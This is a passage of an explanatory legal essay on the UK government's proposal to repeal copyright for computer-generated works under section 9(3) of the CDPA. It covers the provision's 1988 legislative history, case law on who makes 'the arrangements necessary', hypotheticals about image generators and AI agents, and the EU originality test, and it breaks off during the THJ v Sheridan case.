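# The proposed repeal of UK copyright in computer-generated works (section 9(3) CDPA)

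## What section 9(3) protects and what the government proposes

In the United Kingdom, a computer-generated poem, picture or tune can have copyright even if it has no human author. Section 9(3) of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* (CDPA), the main UK copyright statute, treats the person who arranged for the work's creation as its author. On 18 March 2026, the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* proposed removing this protection unless evidence of its value appears. Works that people make with AI assistance would keep their copyright. As of December 2026, Parliament has not acted on the proposal, and section 9(3) is still law.

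The government intends to keep monitoring how people use section 9(3) and what effect it has, and to remove the protection "in the absence of evidence of its ongoing value". Anyone who wants to keep it therefore has to provide that evidence, and a public consultation that ran from December 2024 to February 2025 produced very little. The March 2026 report does not give a date for removal or specify how much evidence would be enough to prevent it.

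Most of that document concerns a different dispute, over whether developers may train AI models on copyright works without permission. Section 9(3) concerns who, if anyone, has rights in a model's output. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 required ministers to report on training, and the document discusses computer-generated works only because the same consultation had covered both subjects.

The official text of the CDPA showed no pending amendment to the relevant sections in the summer of 2026. On 13 October, Caroline Dinenage, chair of the Commons committee on digital, culture, media and sport, wrote to the creative industries minister that the government had not yet set out what regulatory action it intended to take (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). She asked six questions about AI and copyright, none of them about computer-generated works.

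### Copyright, authors and owners

Copyright is a property right in a work. Under section 16 of the CDPA, only the owner may copy the work, issue copies to the public, rent or lend it, perform or show it in public, communicate it to the public (which includes putting it online) or adapt it. Anyone else who does one of these things in the UK to the whole work or a substantial part of it infringes the copyright, unless they have permission or an exception applies, such as those for quotation and news reporting. Copyright protects only expression, so a journalist can stop a rival from copying the wording of an article but not from reporting the facts in it.

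Copyright arises automatically, without an application, as the culture department (DCMS) and the Intellectual Property Office tell freelancers in *A quick guide to protecting your creative work* (2026). Someone who generates an image with AI on a phone may therefore acquire a 50-year property right in it without knowing. Since there is no register, nobody can count how many such rights exist.

A work's author often does not own the copyright in it. Section 9(1) of the CDPA defines the author as the person who creates the work, and section 11(1) makes the author the first owner of any copyright. The main exception is employment. When an employee makes a literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work, or a film, in the course of employment, the employer is the first owner unless the two have agreed otherwise. For example, a staff illustrator at a publisher is the author of her drawings, but the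 publisher owns the copyright from the start. A freelance illustrator usually owns the copyright in her drawings, even commissioned ones, and can transfer it in a signed document.

Authors also have moral rights, which protect their personal connection to the work. The two relevant here are the right to be identified as the author and the right to object to "derogatory treatment", meaning distortion, mutilation or any other change that harms the author's honour or reputation. Authors keep these rights after selling the copyright. They can waive them but cannot transfer them.

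### Authorial and entrepreneurial works

UK law has two types of copyright, which the UK Government calls authorial and entrepreneurial. Authorial copyright covers literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works. Literary works include novels, academic papers, private letters and computer code, including code written by an AI model. An authorial work must be original, which courts now take to mean that it is its author's own intellectual creation.

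Entrepreneurial copyright covers sound recordings, films, broadcasts and the typographical arrangement of published editions (the layout of the printed page). Section 1 of the CDPA requires authorial works to be "original", but not these. Entrepreneurial copyright exists to reward investment and requires no human creativity, so a recording of birdsong gets much the same protection as a recording of an orchestra. The "author" is therefore the producer for a sound recording, the producer and principal director for a film, and the publisher for a printed edition.

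Authorial copyright gives broader protection than copyright in a sound recording. A novelist can control film or videogame adaptations of the novel, but copyright in a sound recording covers only that recording, so its owner cannot stop another band from making its own version of the song. One pop song can involve several rights with different owners. The composer may own the copyright in the music, the lyricist in the words and the record company in the recording, while the performers have rights in their performance.

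### The words of section 9(3) and what follows from them

Section 9(3) applies to authorial works (literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works) that are "computer-generated", which section 178 of the CDPA defines as "generated by computer in circumstances such that there is no human author". The author is ordinarily the first owner of copyright, so without an author the copyright would have no first owner. Section 9(3) therefore provides a deemed author, the person who undertook "the arrangements necessary" for creating the work. That person counts as the author in law although they did not create the work's expression.

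When a general-purpose AI system responds to a prompt, the UK Government considers that the person who undertook the necessary arrangements is usually the person who typed the prompt. The wording could also cover others, such as the company that built the system. Section 178 uses a near-identical formula to define the "producer" of a sound recording or film as the person who undertakes the arrangements necessary for making it. In law, the deemed author of a computer-generated poem is therefore closer to a record producer than to a poet. But the poem is still an authorial work and must be original, which is hard to reconcile with the absence of a human author.

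A deemed author gets fewer rights than an ordinary author, and for a shorter time. Copyright in an ordinary authorial work lasts until 70 years after the end of the calendar year in which the author died. For a computer-generated work, section 12(7) of the CDPA sets a term of 50 years, which starts at the end of the year of making. The March 2026 report loosely describes this as 50 years "from the date of creation", but an image generated on 14 February 2026 keeps its copyright until the end of 2076, about ten and a half months longer than a count from that date would give. Neither publication nor the deemed author's death affects the term.

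*Public Domain Day 2026*, a commentary from the law firm DLA Piper, supposes that the saxophonist Charlie Parker was British and that the CDPA already applied when he wrote "Yardbird Suite" in 1946. Parker died in 1955, so copyright in the composition would have lasted 79 years, until 1 January 2026. If he had instead asked an AI system for a classic bebop track with a smooth melody, the copyright would probably have ended on 1 January 1997. The gap would be much wider for a composer who lived to old age.

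The second difference is that a deemed author has neither of the two moral rights described above. Section 79 of the CDPA excludes "any computer-generated work" from the right to be identified, and section 81 excludes it from the right to object to derogatory treatment. A person who generates a short story from a prompt can license it and sue someone who copies it, but has no statutory right to be credited or to object if a magazine rewrites the ending. This makes no difference for software, because the same two sections exclude all computer programs, including those that people write themselves.

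### Three classes of AI output

Repeal would affect an output differently depending on where its creative expression came from and whether the output is a recording or film.

In an AI-assisted work, a person uses AI as a tool and the creative expression is still theirs. For example, a photographer might use an AI editor to remove a stranger from the background of a picture. The picture has a human author, so it falls outside the definition of "computer-generated" in section 178, and ordinary authorial copyright applies as it would if the photographer had retouched it by hand.

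Wholly AI-generated text, images and music express no person's creative choices. If a café owner types "watercolour of a lighthouse" into an image generator and prints the first result on the menu, any copyright in the picture would come from section 9(3). The same chatbot can produce an AI-assisted work, by tidying the sentences of a story its user wrote, or a wholly AI-generated one, by writing the whole story from a one-line request.

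Sound recordings and films are a separate class because their copyright does not require human creativity. A podcaster who uses AI to generate theme music and downloads the audio file has a sound recording, with the same type of copyright as a recording of birdsong. Similarly, an AI-generated video clip is a film.

| Output | Copyright today | Term | The two moral rights | After repeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
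| AI-assisted work | Authorial, with a human author | Author's life plus 70 years | Yes, except for computer programs | No change |
| Wholly AI-generated text, image or music | Authorial, through section 9(3) | 50 years from the end of the year of making | None | Protection ends |
| Sound recording | Entrepreneurial; the producer is the author | 50 years from the end of the year of making, or 70 from the end of the year of release | None for the producer | No change |
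| Film | Entrepreneurial; the producer and principal director are the authors | 70 years after the last death among the director, writers and composer; 50 years from the end of the year of making if the film had none of them | The director's, unless the film is computer-generated | No change |

Repeal would affect only text, images and music generated wholly by AI. The UK Government expected "some impact" on text and images that AI produces without a human creator, and noted that AI-generated music and video could still be protected as sound recordings, films and broadcasts. Protection as a sound recording covers the recording of a song, but not its composition or lyrics.

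Suppose that in 2026 a user generates a complete song, with lyrics and vocals, from a short prompt and releases it. Today section 9(3) gives the music and lyrics copyright until the end of 2076, and a separate copyright in the recording lasts until the end of 2096. After repeal, a song made in the same way would have only the recording right. Its owner could still act against someone who uploaded the audio file to a streaming service, but a band could learn the tune by ear and record its own version without paying the owner.

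Printed text would keep much weaker protection after repeal. When a publisher releases an AI-written novel, section 15 of the CDPA gives its typographical arrangement copyright for 25 years from the end of the year of first publication. This right covers only facsimile copies, so the publisher could object to a competitor who photocopied the pages but not to one who retyped the book. An AI-generated image, like the lighthouse on the café's menu, would have no such protection, so anyone could copy it.

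## 1977 to 1988: why Parliament protected works with no human author

In the 1970s and 1980s, computers began to produce commercially valuable material that no one had written or drawn. A weather service could feed readings from its stations into a computer and get back a map. Companies and government departments produced statistical tables similarly. Some firms were also building expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to a particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. The UK Government gives all of these as examples of output that section 9(3) was meant to protect because people considered it valuable but it did not clearly have copyright.

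Under the Copyright Act 1956, then in force, a literary or artistic work had copyright only if it had an author, and it was hard to say who the author of the weather service's map was. Someone had written the program, but perhaps years earlier and without any particular map in mind. Someone else had supplied the readings, and a third person may only have started the machine. If none of them was the map's author, a rival could reprint it without paying.

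### The computer as a tool

*Copyright and designs law* (1977), the report of an official review chaired by the High Court judge Sir John Whitford, treated a computer as a tool, like a paintbrush but much more sophisticated. The Whitford Committee therefore considered the author of the output to be whoever had devised the instructions and originated the data. These would often be different people, who would then be joint authors. A joint owner of copyright cannot license the work alone, so a weather service that used someone else's program might have needed the programmer's consent to sell its own maps, unless their contract said otherwise. The committee accepted that joint authorship could cause problems but saw no need for a special rule.

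Ministers asked everyone who had given evidence to the committee to comment on its recommendations by the end of 1977. More than 100 did so, but in March 1978 a minister told MPs that some important organisations had asked for more time, according to Hansard (1978), the official record of Parliament's debates. The government returned to the authorship of computer output in a 1981 consultation paper, *Reform of the Law relating to Copyright, Designs and Performers' Protection*.

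In 1985 Whitford decided the point as a judge, in *Express Newspapers v Liverpool Daily Post*. The *Daily Express* ran a prize competition, giving out cards with five-letter codes and printing grids of letters for readers to check them against. The Liverpool paper reprinted the grids. It argued that a computer had produced them, so they had no author and no copyright. Whitford rejected this because a programmer had written the programs that produced the grids, and the computer had only carried out his instructions. In Whitford's view, calling the computer the author was as unrealistic as calling a pen the author of what someone writes with it.

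In April 1986 the government set out its plans for a new copyright act in a White Paper, *Intellectual Property and Innovation*. *The Curious Case of Computer-Generated Works* (Goold 2021) recounts that the White Paper identified three possible authors of computer output: the creator of the program, the originator of the data and the person running the computer. The government declined to choose between them because responses to the 1981 paper had persuaded it that "no practical problems" arose from the lack of a specific rule. Courts would therefore go on asking who, if anyone, had provided "the essential skill and labour", and there would be no copyright if no one had.

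In the White Paper, the government had therefore considered output that involved no human skill and decided to leave it unprotected. Eighteen months later, the government introduced a Bill that would protect such output.

### How the special rule entered the Bill

On 21 November 1986 the minister Geoffrey Pattie told MPs that the government was drafting a Bill based on the White Paper and would consult experts on draft clauses (Hansard, 1986). Lord Beaverbrook introduced the Bill in the House of Lords on 28 October 1987. When peers first debated it, on 12 November, Lord Young of Graffham, the trade and industry secretary, presented its treatment of artificial intelligence as new. The Lords do not amend a Bill before that debate, so the Bill must have contained the rule when it was introduced. The government therefore changed its mind between April 1986 and October 1987, probably while drafting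 the Bill.

Parliament seems to have acted mainly because of lobbying. *Time to repeal section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act* (2025), an article based on archival research, found that lobbyists considered the 1956 Act inadequate because they thought it protected computer output only when a human author had direct control over the work's conception and execution. The *Express* decision only partly reassured them, because the programmer in that case had set out to make those particular grids. The programmer and user of an expert system, by contrast, may not know what it will recommend until it does so.

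According to *The UK's Curious Case of Copyright for AI-Generated Works* (Ong, 2025), investors worried that if competitors could copy a system's output, the system would be worth less and there would be less reason to build a better one. This argument is reasonable, but the case for the new rule rested on what might happen as the technology improved. Ong cites no investment that the old law had deterred, and the White Paper had found no practical problem.

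Lord Young made that case on 12 November. He called the Bill the first copyright legislation in the world that "attempts to deal specifically with the advent of artificial intelligence", in words that the UK Government quoted in March 2026. The aim was to let people invest in future AI systems "with confidence". (The government now doubts that this reasoning still applies, since AI output has become so cheap to produce.)

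### What peers and MPs said about it

The Lords began to examine the Bill clause by clause on 30 November 1987, and the first amendment would have deleted the word "original" from the description of authorial works. According to Hansard (1987), Lord Williams of Elvel, who led for the Labour opposition, wanted the government to say what the word meant rather than remove it. Neither the 1911 nor the 1956 Copyright Act had defined it, and he thought it circular for Parliament to protect "original" works and then leave the courts to decide what those were.

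Lord Denning, a retired judge, replied that the word simply meant that the author had written the work himself and had not copied it. Lord Lloyd of Hampstead pointed out that the courts had not demanded much creativity, since even railway timetables had qualified. Lord Beaverbrook, for the government, gave a slightly more demanding definition, under which the author must have created the work independently and used "a sufficient degree of skill, knowledge, creative labour, taste or judgment". None of the speakers asked how a work with no human author could meet this test.

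Another exchange in the same debate helps to explain the omission. Lord Howie of Troon, who published engineering magazines, described an article of his that an editor, lawyers and sub-editors had all altered, and asked who its author was. Lord Beaverbrook answered that authorship was "quite separate" from originality. The Bill kept the two separate for computer output as well. Clause 9(3) identified the author, while clause 1 still required originality, with no adjustment for works that had no human author.

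Lord Williams withdrew his amendment. He observed that the Act would have to last for 20 or 30 years, during which the courts might decide that the concept of originality had changed. The courts later decided that it had, which made the gap between the two clauses much more obvious.

Early in 1988, the government took moral rights away from deemed authors. Lord Beaverbrook moved amendments to exclude computer-generated works from the right to be identified as the author and the right to object to changes. He said moral rights concern the personal nature of creative effort, and the person who makes the necessary arrangements for such a work "will not himself have made any personal, creative effort". Hansard's *Copyright, Designs and Patents Bill* shows that peers agreed to the first amendment without debate.

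This explanation is hard to reconcile with his statement to peers in November that an authorial work needs an author's independent creation and a sufficient degree of skill, labour or judgment. He now said that the deemed author of a computer-generated work contributes no personal creative effort. Both statements could be true, because someone might use skill in collecting data and setting up a computer without being creative. But together they leave very little that could make a computer-generated work original.

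The Bill had its second reading in the Commons on 28 April 1988. The minister Kenneth Clarke, introducing its 285 clauses and eight schedules, told MPs that as far as he knew the Bill was free of party controversy (Hansard (1988)). Bryan Gould, trade spokesman for the Labour opposition, praised the computer provision for tackling the problem "ahead of anybody else in the world" (quoted in Goold).

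On 2 November 1988 Lord Young asked the Lords to accept a group of Commons amendments, most of them about old works whose authors nobody can identify. One changed the clause on how long copyright lasts so that the ordinary rules would not apply to computer-generated works (Hansard, 1988). This distinguished works with no human author, such as a computer-generated table, from works whose human author is unknown, such as an anonymous pamphlet. The Bill became law on 15 November 1988.

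### An author's copyright for a producer

*Time to repeal section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act* shows that the lobbyists wanted a related right, similar to the protection for sound recordings and films, rather than authorial copyright. The right would have belonged to whoever organised and paid for the output, as the right in a sound recording belongs to its producer, and would not have required originality. Parliament could have created it by adding computer output to the list of entrepreneurial works in clause 1.

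Ministers had no objection in principle to rights that protect investment. On 30 November Lord Beaverbrook defended publishers' copyright in typographical arrangements, even though few foreign laws recognise it. Lord Williams asked the broader question of whether the Bill should blur the line between authors' rights and "neighbouring rights", meaning those of record producers, broadcasters and performers. Other European countries kept the two separate. According to Hansard, Lord Beaverbrook replied that the owners of neighbouring rights sometimes felt like second-class citizens, and that treating recordings and broadcasts as "works" would improve their status. When Lord Williams pressed him on whether the government meant to diverge from its European partners, Lord Beaverbrook promised to answer in writing.

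Section 9(3) mixes the two types of right. It gives copyright to someone much like a record producer but still requires the work to be original, a condition designed for authors.

Goold argues that this made the provision incoherent from the day it was enacted, because an original work needs a human who supplies the originality. A work with such a person has a human author and is not computer-generated, while a work without one is not original and has no copyright. On this reasoning, section 9(3) can never protect anything that ordinary copyright would not.

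There are two obvious ways to reconcile section 9(3) with the originality requirement. One is to read "original" as meaning only "not copied", a test that a computer's output could meet. This is close to what Lord Denning told the House. Goold rejects this reading because the Act already has a separate "not copied" rule for recordings and films, so "original" must mean something more. Lord Beaverbrook's definition supports him, since it required skill or judgment as well as independent creation. The other way is to read section 9(3) as an exception to originality, which would in effect turn it into the related right that the lobbyists wanted. Goold objects that the Act's text contains no such exception, since section 1 does not list computer-generated works as a separate category and section 9 is about who the author is.

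I find one of Goold's supporting arguments weaker.

The White Paper said that output made without human skill would have no copyright, and Goold takes this as a sign that computer-generated works still had to be original. But the White Paper also said there should be no special rule, and Parliament then enacted one, so it is at least as plausible that the government had abandoned the White Paper's position altogether.

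The problem was less visible in 1988 than it is now. Even a railway timetable could be original then, so a person who gathered statistics and set up a computer to tabulate them could plausibly claim enough skill and labour. But under the approach in *Express*, that person would also have been an ordinary author and would not have needed section 9(3). The courts have since been willing to give ordinary authorial copyright to highly automated output. *Time to repeal section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act* argues that this leaves fewer and fewer works for the section to cover.

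A producer's right would have avoided the question of originality, and Parliament could have limited it to output that was expensive to make. The EU created a similar right for database makers in 1996, which depends on substantial investment. Section 9(3) has no such condition, so it treats a weather map made with costly equipment the same as a picture generated from a one-line prompt.

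## Who makes "the arrangements necessary": the case law since 1988

Under section 9(3), the author of a computer-generated work is the person who undertook "the arrangements necessary" for its creation, but the CDPA does not define those words. The only judgment known to have applied them, in 2006, concerned a coin-operated pool game. Judges have more often considered the near-identical definition of a film or record producer. A court deciding who is the author of an AI-generated image under section 9(3) would probably draw on that judgment and the producer cases.

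### The pool game

Nova Productions, a British maker of arcade machines, finished the game Pocket Money in 2001. It showed a pool table from above, and the player turned a knob to aim the cue and pressed a button to take the shot. According to SCL's *Pool Cues and Computer Games* (2007), a note for technology lawyers, each pocket had a different cash value and a row of dots helped the player aim. Nova took more than £2 million in orders in the first half of 2002.

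Two other companies then brought out pool games, Mazooma's Jackpot Pool and Bell-Fruit's Trick Shot. Nova sued both, and Mr Justice Kitchin decided the case in the High Court as *Nova Productions Ltd v Mazooma Games Ltd & Ors* (2006). A major part of Nova's complaint was that its rivals had copied what players saw, so it relied on copyright in the individual frames on the screen. It did not allege that they had copied its code or any particular image file.

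David Jones, one of Nova's two directors, said that he had designed the graphics and written the program. The program stored a picture of the table and many pictures of the cue, each at a different angle. To make a frame, it laid the right picture of the cue over the table, along with the balls. A quick succession of frames made the cue appear to move, as in a cartoon. Jones had therefore made all the parts, but nobody had drawn the frame that appeared when a particular player lined up a particular shot.

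Kitchin held that each frame was an artistic work, which the defendants did not seem to dispute. He assumed for this purpose that Jones had done all the creative work. Kitchin did not decide whether Jones or his program had created the frames. If it was the program, Jones was still the author under section 9(3), because he had devised the appearance of the game's elements and the "rules and logic" that produced each frame, and had written the program.

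Kitchin also considered whether the player might be an author, since the player affected what appeared on the screen. He held that the player was not an ordinary author, because he had contributed no artistic skill or labour, and not a deemed author, because he had undertaken none of the necessary arrangements. "All he has done is to play the game," Kitchin wrote. Yet he accepted elsewhere in the judgment that the sequence of images depended "in very large part" on how someone played. A person can therefore strongly influence a computer's output without being its author in either sense.

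Kitchin said only what would follow "in so far as" the frames were computer-generated, although Ong and CMS's *Computer software copyright*, a law firm's note on the appeal, both say he held that they were. Even the one judgment on section 9(3) therefore does not clearly identify a work that the provision protected. Kitchin discusses the provision in a few paragraphs and does not ask how a frame with no human author could be original.

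The point made no difference to the result, because Nova lost on infringement. According to Pinsent Masons' *Pool games did not infringe the game that inspired them, says court* (2006), Pocket Money had inspired features of the other two games, but those features were not a substantial part of Pocket Money. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision in March 2007. The Register (2007) quotes Lord Justice Jacob as saying that it is legitimate to write a program that emulates another without copying its code or graphics. *Nova Productions Ltd v Mazooma Games Ltd & Ors (CA)*, a summary by the barristers' chambers 5RB, lists infringement, substantial part and the status of a series of images among the issues on appeal, but not authorship.

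### Almost 21 years without another ruling

No judgment published by December 2026 appears to have applied section 9(3) since then. Lewis Silkin's *Originality and GUIs* (2023) called the provision "rarely-litigated", and the UK Government noted in March 2026 that similar laws in India, New Zealand, Hong Kong and Singapore are also largely untested.

One likely reason is that claimants suing over a computer's output prefer to argue that a human created it. In *THJ v Sheridan* (Court of Appeal, 2023), software had produced charts of financial risk and price. The claimants argued that every chart was the intellectual creation of Mr Mitchell, who wrote the software. If that argument succeeds, the charts get the longer term of ordinary copyright, and the claimant does not need section 9(3).

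The best-known British case on generative AI, *Getty Images v Stability AI*, did not concern who owns a generated image, either in the High Court or on appeal. Getty, a picture agency, sued the developer of the image model Stable Diffusion for infringing its rights. It largely lost in the High Court in November 2025, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* describes its appeal a year later as another attempt to hold Stability liable for copyright infringement.

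One part of the 2025 judgment might still support an argument that the developer is the deemed author. Some of the model's images had included Getty's watermark. Mondaq's *Getty Image loses copyright infringement claim against Stability AI* reports that the judge held Stability, not the user who entered the prompt, responsible for the resulting trade mark infringement, because Stability had ultimate control over the training data. But this was a ruling on liability under a different law, and the watermark came from data the user had not chosen, whereas users do choose the subject of the pictures they request.

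### How courts identify a producer

In 2008 Per Wimmer, a financier, took the cameraman Stephen Slater to Nepal to film him skydiving over Mount Everest. Wimmer covered most of Slater's travel costs but paid him no fee, and they had no written contract. Danish television later broadcast two minutes and 13 seconds of the footage without Slater's permission, and he sued. In *Slater v Wimmer* (2012), Judge Birss of the Patents County Court had to decide who had undertaken "the arrangements necessary" for making the film.

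Birss considered five candidates. The expedition company had organised the skydive, but not the filming. A media company had supplied some of the equipment, and a filmmaker had recommended Slater, but neither had agreed to make the film. Slater had shot the footage and decided where to point the camera, but Birss thought Wimmer had the best claim, since the filming happened only because Wimmer had decided on it. Wimmer had also engaged a second cameraman, a photographer and a cinematographer. As the film's principal director, Slater was a joint author under the Act, so the two men owned the copyright together.

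Birss relied partly on *Century Communications v Mayfair Entertainment* (1993), a case about a film made in China. A Chinese company had hired the director and actors and controlled all the work there. The judge still held that the necessary arrangements had been made by a Hong Kong company, which had initiated the film, organised what was needed to make it and paid for it.

A dispute over skating music was decided the same way. The ice dancers Torvill and Dean wanted a recording to skate to, and a Mr Pullen engaged a conductor to produce it. The conductor booked and paid for the studio, hired 51 musicians and a sound engineer, and covered the meals and taxis. But 5RB reports that in 1994 the court held that the skaters' service company had undertaken the arrangements, through Pullen, and that the conductor had merely made the recording.

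Paying for a work helps a person's claim but is not enough. In *Beggars Banquet v Carlton Television* (1993), the judge thought it arguable that the relevant person was whoever was directly responsible for the production costs, not a bank that had lent the money. Birss agreed that one cannot go "too far up the chain" from the making of the film.

These cases depended on who started the project, who organised it, who paid and who had control. Initiative seems to matter most. The Chinese company, the conductor and Slater all controlled the practical work, but each lost to the party that had wanted the work and engaged someone to make it. Birss warned, however, that the question is "highly fact sensitive".

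A court applying section 9(3) would not have to follow the film cases, but they are a closer guide than they might seem. Until Parliament's 1996 amendment made the director an author alongside the producer, the person who made the arrangements was a film's only author, just as a computer-generated work has only its deemed author. The judge in *Century Communications* therefore treated the company behind the project as the author, even though this meant the director would not be an author.

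The film cases are harder to reconcile with *Nova*. Kitchin did not mention them when he discussed section 9(3). He relied on what Jones had designed, not on whether Jones had started or paid for the project. The distinction made no difference in *Nova*, because Jones did both the design and much of the organising. It could matter for an AI image generator, where one company designs the system and somebody else decides to make a picture with it.

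### One image, four candidates

Suppose Aisha, who works in marketing for a chain of garden centres, needs a picture for a spring poster. She types "a fox asleep in a wheelbarrow of tulips" into an image generator, using her employer's subscription, and accepts the first result. One company runs the service, and another developed the model. If the picture expresses none of Aisha's creative choices, a court would have to choose its author from Aisha, her employer and the two companies.

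| Candidate | Initiative | Organisation | Finance | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aisha (user) | Decided to make this picture | Wrote and entered the prompt | None | Chose the subject and accepted the result |
| Her employer | Wanted a poster | Gave her the task and the subscription | Paid her salary and the subscription | Could instruct her or reject the picture |
| Service operator | None for this picture | Ran the service | Paid for the computing, out of customers' fees | Set the filters and default settings |
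| Model developer | None for this picture | Built and trained the model | Paid for training | Shaped how the model turns any prompt into a picture |

The factors favour Aisha and her employer. Between the two, the usual rule is that an employer owns what an employee makes at work. That rule covers works "made by an employee", and someone might object that a computer made this one. The employer could then argue that it undertook the arrangements itself, through Aisha, as the skaters' company did through Pullen, which would make it both the deemed author and the owner. Which argument a court accepts hardly matters in practice, because there are no moral rights in a computer-generated work and its term does not depend on anyone's lifespan.

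A freelancer would be a harder case. If the garden centre commissioned an illustrator to paint the fox, she would normally keep the copyright. If she generated the image instead, the garden centre could cite the conductor's case. He had organised and paid for everything but lost because someone else had engaged him. She could reply that the garden centre had asked only for a poster and left the rest to her. I doubt either side would be confident of winning, so they would do well to settle ownership in their contract.

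The service operator has a weak claim to this picture. Its role resembles that of the recording studio the conductor booked, and the court in that case considered only the conductor and Pullen. The operator's claim would be stronger if it had written most of the prompt. On a greetings-card website, for example, a customer might enter only a name and an age, while the operator adds a long hidden description of the scene and style. That customer's role is much closer to that of the player of Pocket Money.

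The developer's best argument comes from *Nova*. Like Jones, it built the system that produces the images, and it could compare Aisha to a player who merely operates the controls. But Jones had drawn every cue and ball and written the rules for combining them. *Copyright in Generative Deep Learning* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2021) contrasts programs that follow a programmer's explicit rules with generative models, whose output depends on what they have learned from data. The developer of Aisha's model did not plan any particular fox or wheelbarrow. It also spent its money on a general-purpose model, which makes it remote from the creation of any one image.

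The comparison between Aisha and the player is not very convincing either. The player wanted to win a game and produced the images as a by-product, whereas Aisha wanted a picture, said what should be in it and caused the computer to make it. Her lack of artistic input does not defeat her claim to be the deemed author, because Kitchin treated artistic contribution and necessary arrangements as separate questions.

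Developers may not want these rights in any case. OpenAI told the UK Government that it does not claim copyright in generated outputs, and some services' terms assign any rights to the user.

The government's view that the author "will usually be" the person who entered the prompt is therefore reasonable for someone who uses an image generator on their own behalf, although the government cited no judgment to support it. The view is less accurate for employees, because their employers will generally own the copyright and may themselves be the deemed authors. It also does not fit the greetings-card website, where the customer enters only a small part of the prompt.

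### When an agent writes the prompts

An AI agent can plan and carry out a task with many steps without asking for instructions at each one. Suppose a baker tells an agent to promote her shop before Christmas and gives it a budget of £500. The agent decides that posters would help, writes 40 prompts, sends them to another company's image service and publishes the six best results. The baker did not ask for pictures and never sees the prompts.

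Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, notes that UK law does not treat agentic systems as a distinct category, so a court would have to apply the same 1988 wording. The government's rule of thumb does not help much here, because the baker entered a prompt but the agent wrote the prompts that produced the images. The agent is not a legal person, so it cannot own copyright. If the agent's operator holds the account with the image service, the operator might even argue that it entered those prompts itself.

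The baker has a good answer to this in the film cases. The Hong Kong company left the hiring and filming to others, and the skaters' company left the conductor to find 51 musicians, yet delegating even nearly all the work did not defeat either company's claim to have undertaken the necessary arrangements. Like those companies, the baker started the project, paid for it and could have stopped it.

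But both companies had set out to make a particular film or recording, while the baker asked for customers, not pictures. A rival claimant could compare her to the expedition company in *Slater*, which organised the skydive but not the filming. The agent's operator could add that its own instructions determine how the agent divides up a task, much as Jones's rules determined each frame.

A court would probably still choose the baker, because the operator's instructions are the same for every customer and have nothing to do with her shop. Birss also considered whether Slater's footage might have no producer, and thought that would be wrong. If a court took the same approach to section 9(3), it would look for the person with the best claim, even if that claim was not especially strong.

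The baker's position would be weaker if she were less involved in the project. Suppose a programmer sets up an agent to design and sell T-shirts indefinitely, and an investor pays the running costs. The investor looks like the bank in *Beggars Banquet*, so the programmer has the better claim to the early designs. But if the programmer leaves after a year and the agent carries on, it is unclear whether the original setup still counts as the arrangements necessary for a shirt designed long afterwards, or whether the investor now makes those arrangements by continuing to pay. The film cases don't settle this, because none of them involved a production that kept starting new films by itself.

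## 2009 to 2023: an originality test that seems to need a human

When the CDPA became law in 1988, a literary or artistic work was original if its author had not copied it and had put enough skill, judgment or labour into it. The second condition was easy to meet. According to Derclaye's *Assessing the impact and reception of the Court of Justice* (2014), judges also gave credit for time, experience, expense and investment, so hard work could earn copyright without any creativity. The courts never settled whether an author needed skill, judgment and labour together or only one of them.

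The current originality test, that a work must be its "author's own intellectual creation", comes from EU law. At first it applied only to computer programs, photographs and databases. The UK wrote it into the CDPA only for databases, and its courts kept applying the older British test to software. Between 2009 and 2012, three rulings by the European Court of Justice extended the EU test and showed how far it differed from the British one. The UK was then a member state, so its courts had to follow the rulings.

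### Three rulings from the European Court

Infopaq, a media monitoring company, scanned Danish newspaper articles, converted them into text and sent short extracts to its subscribers. In *Infopaq International A/S v Danske Dagblades Forening* (2009), a Danish court asked the European Court of Justice whether copying such an extract could infringe copyright. The Court of Justice held that copying as few as 11 consecutive words could, if those words expressed the author's own intellectual creation.

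The Court reached that answer by reading the test into the 2001 Information Society Directive, which gives authors throughout the EU the right to control copying but does not define originality. Derclaye writes that the Court often filled such gaps, even where silence could have meant that the directive left the question to member states. After *Infopaq*, the test covered literary works and, in her view, arguably every other type of work.

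In *Painer* (2011), the Court explained what an intellectual creation is. A photographer had sued newspaper publishers over portraits she had taken, and the Court held that even something as simple as a portrait could qualify. A portrait photographer chooses the background, pose and lighting, then the framing, angle and atmosphere. Through such "free and creative choices", she can give the picture her "personal touch".

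Advocate General Trstenjak, who advised the Court in *Painer*, wrote that the law protects "only human creations", though the human may use a technical aid such as a camera. Goold relies on this remark to show that originality requires a person. But an Advocate General's opinion does not bind the Court, and nobody in the case claimed copyright in a picture without a photographer.

*Football Dataco* (2012) concerned the fixture lists of the English and Scottish football leagues. Drawing up a season's fixtures takes a great deal of skill and labour, but the Court held that this does not count unless it produces a creative selection or arrangement. Where rules or technical constraints leave no room for creative freedom, the result is not original. The case was about databases, for which the UK had already adopted the EU wording, but it mattered more widely because it showed that that wording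 excluded much of the skill and labour British judges had been willing to reward.

That was bad news for the weather maps and statistical tables that ministers had in mind in 1988. The best argument for protecting them had been the effort that went into them. (The UK Government thinks that the separate EU-derived right for database makers now probably covers compilations of weather data.)

The new test also made section 9(3) harder to apply. Someone who gathers figures for a computer to tabulate is no longer the table's ordinary author unless she also makes creative choices. More tables therefore have no human author and count as computer-generated works, but they seem to fail the same originality test.

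UK judges disagreed about how much the originality test had changed. Goold notes that Judge Birss saw little practical difference between the two tests in a 2012 case. In a software dispute, the Court of Appeal thought that if the directive had changed the British test, it had "raised rather than lowered the hurdle" (quoted in The IPKat's *The GUIs at issue in THJ*, 2023).

### The options charts

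The Court of Appeal settled the matter in *THJ v Sheridan* in November 2023, almost three years after EU law stopped applying directly in the UK. The case began with a failed business partnership. Andrew Mitchell, a British software developer, had written a program to help him trade options, which are contracts to buy or sell an asset at a set price. The program turned market data into charts of risk and price. Daniel Sheridan, who taught options trading in Chicago, used it with his students. His licence ended on 25 January 2016, and two days later he showed the charts in a YouTube presentation and an online class.

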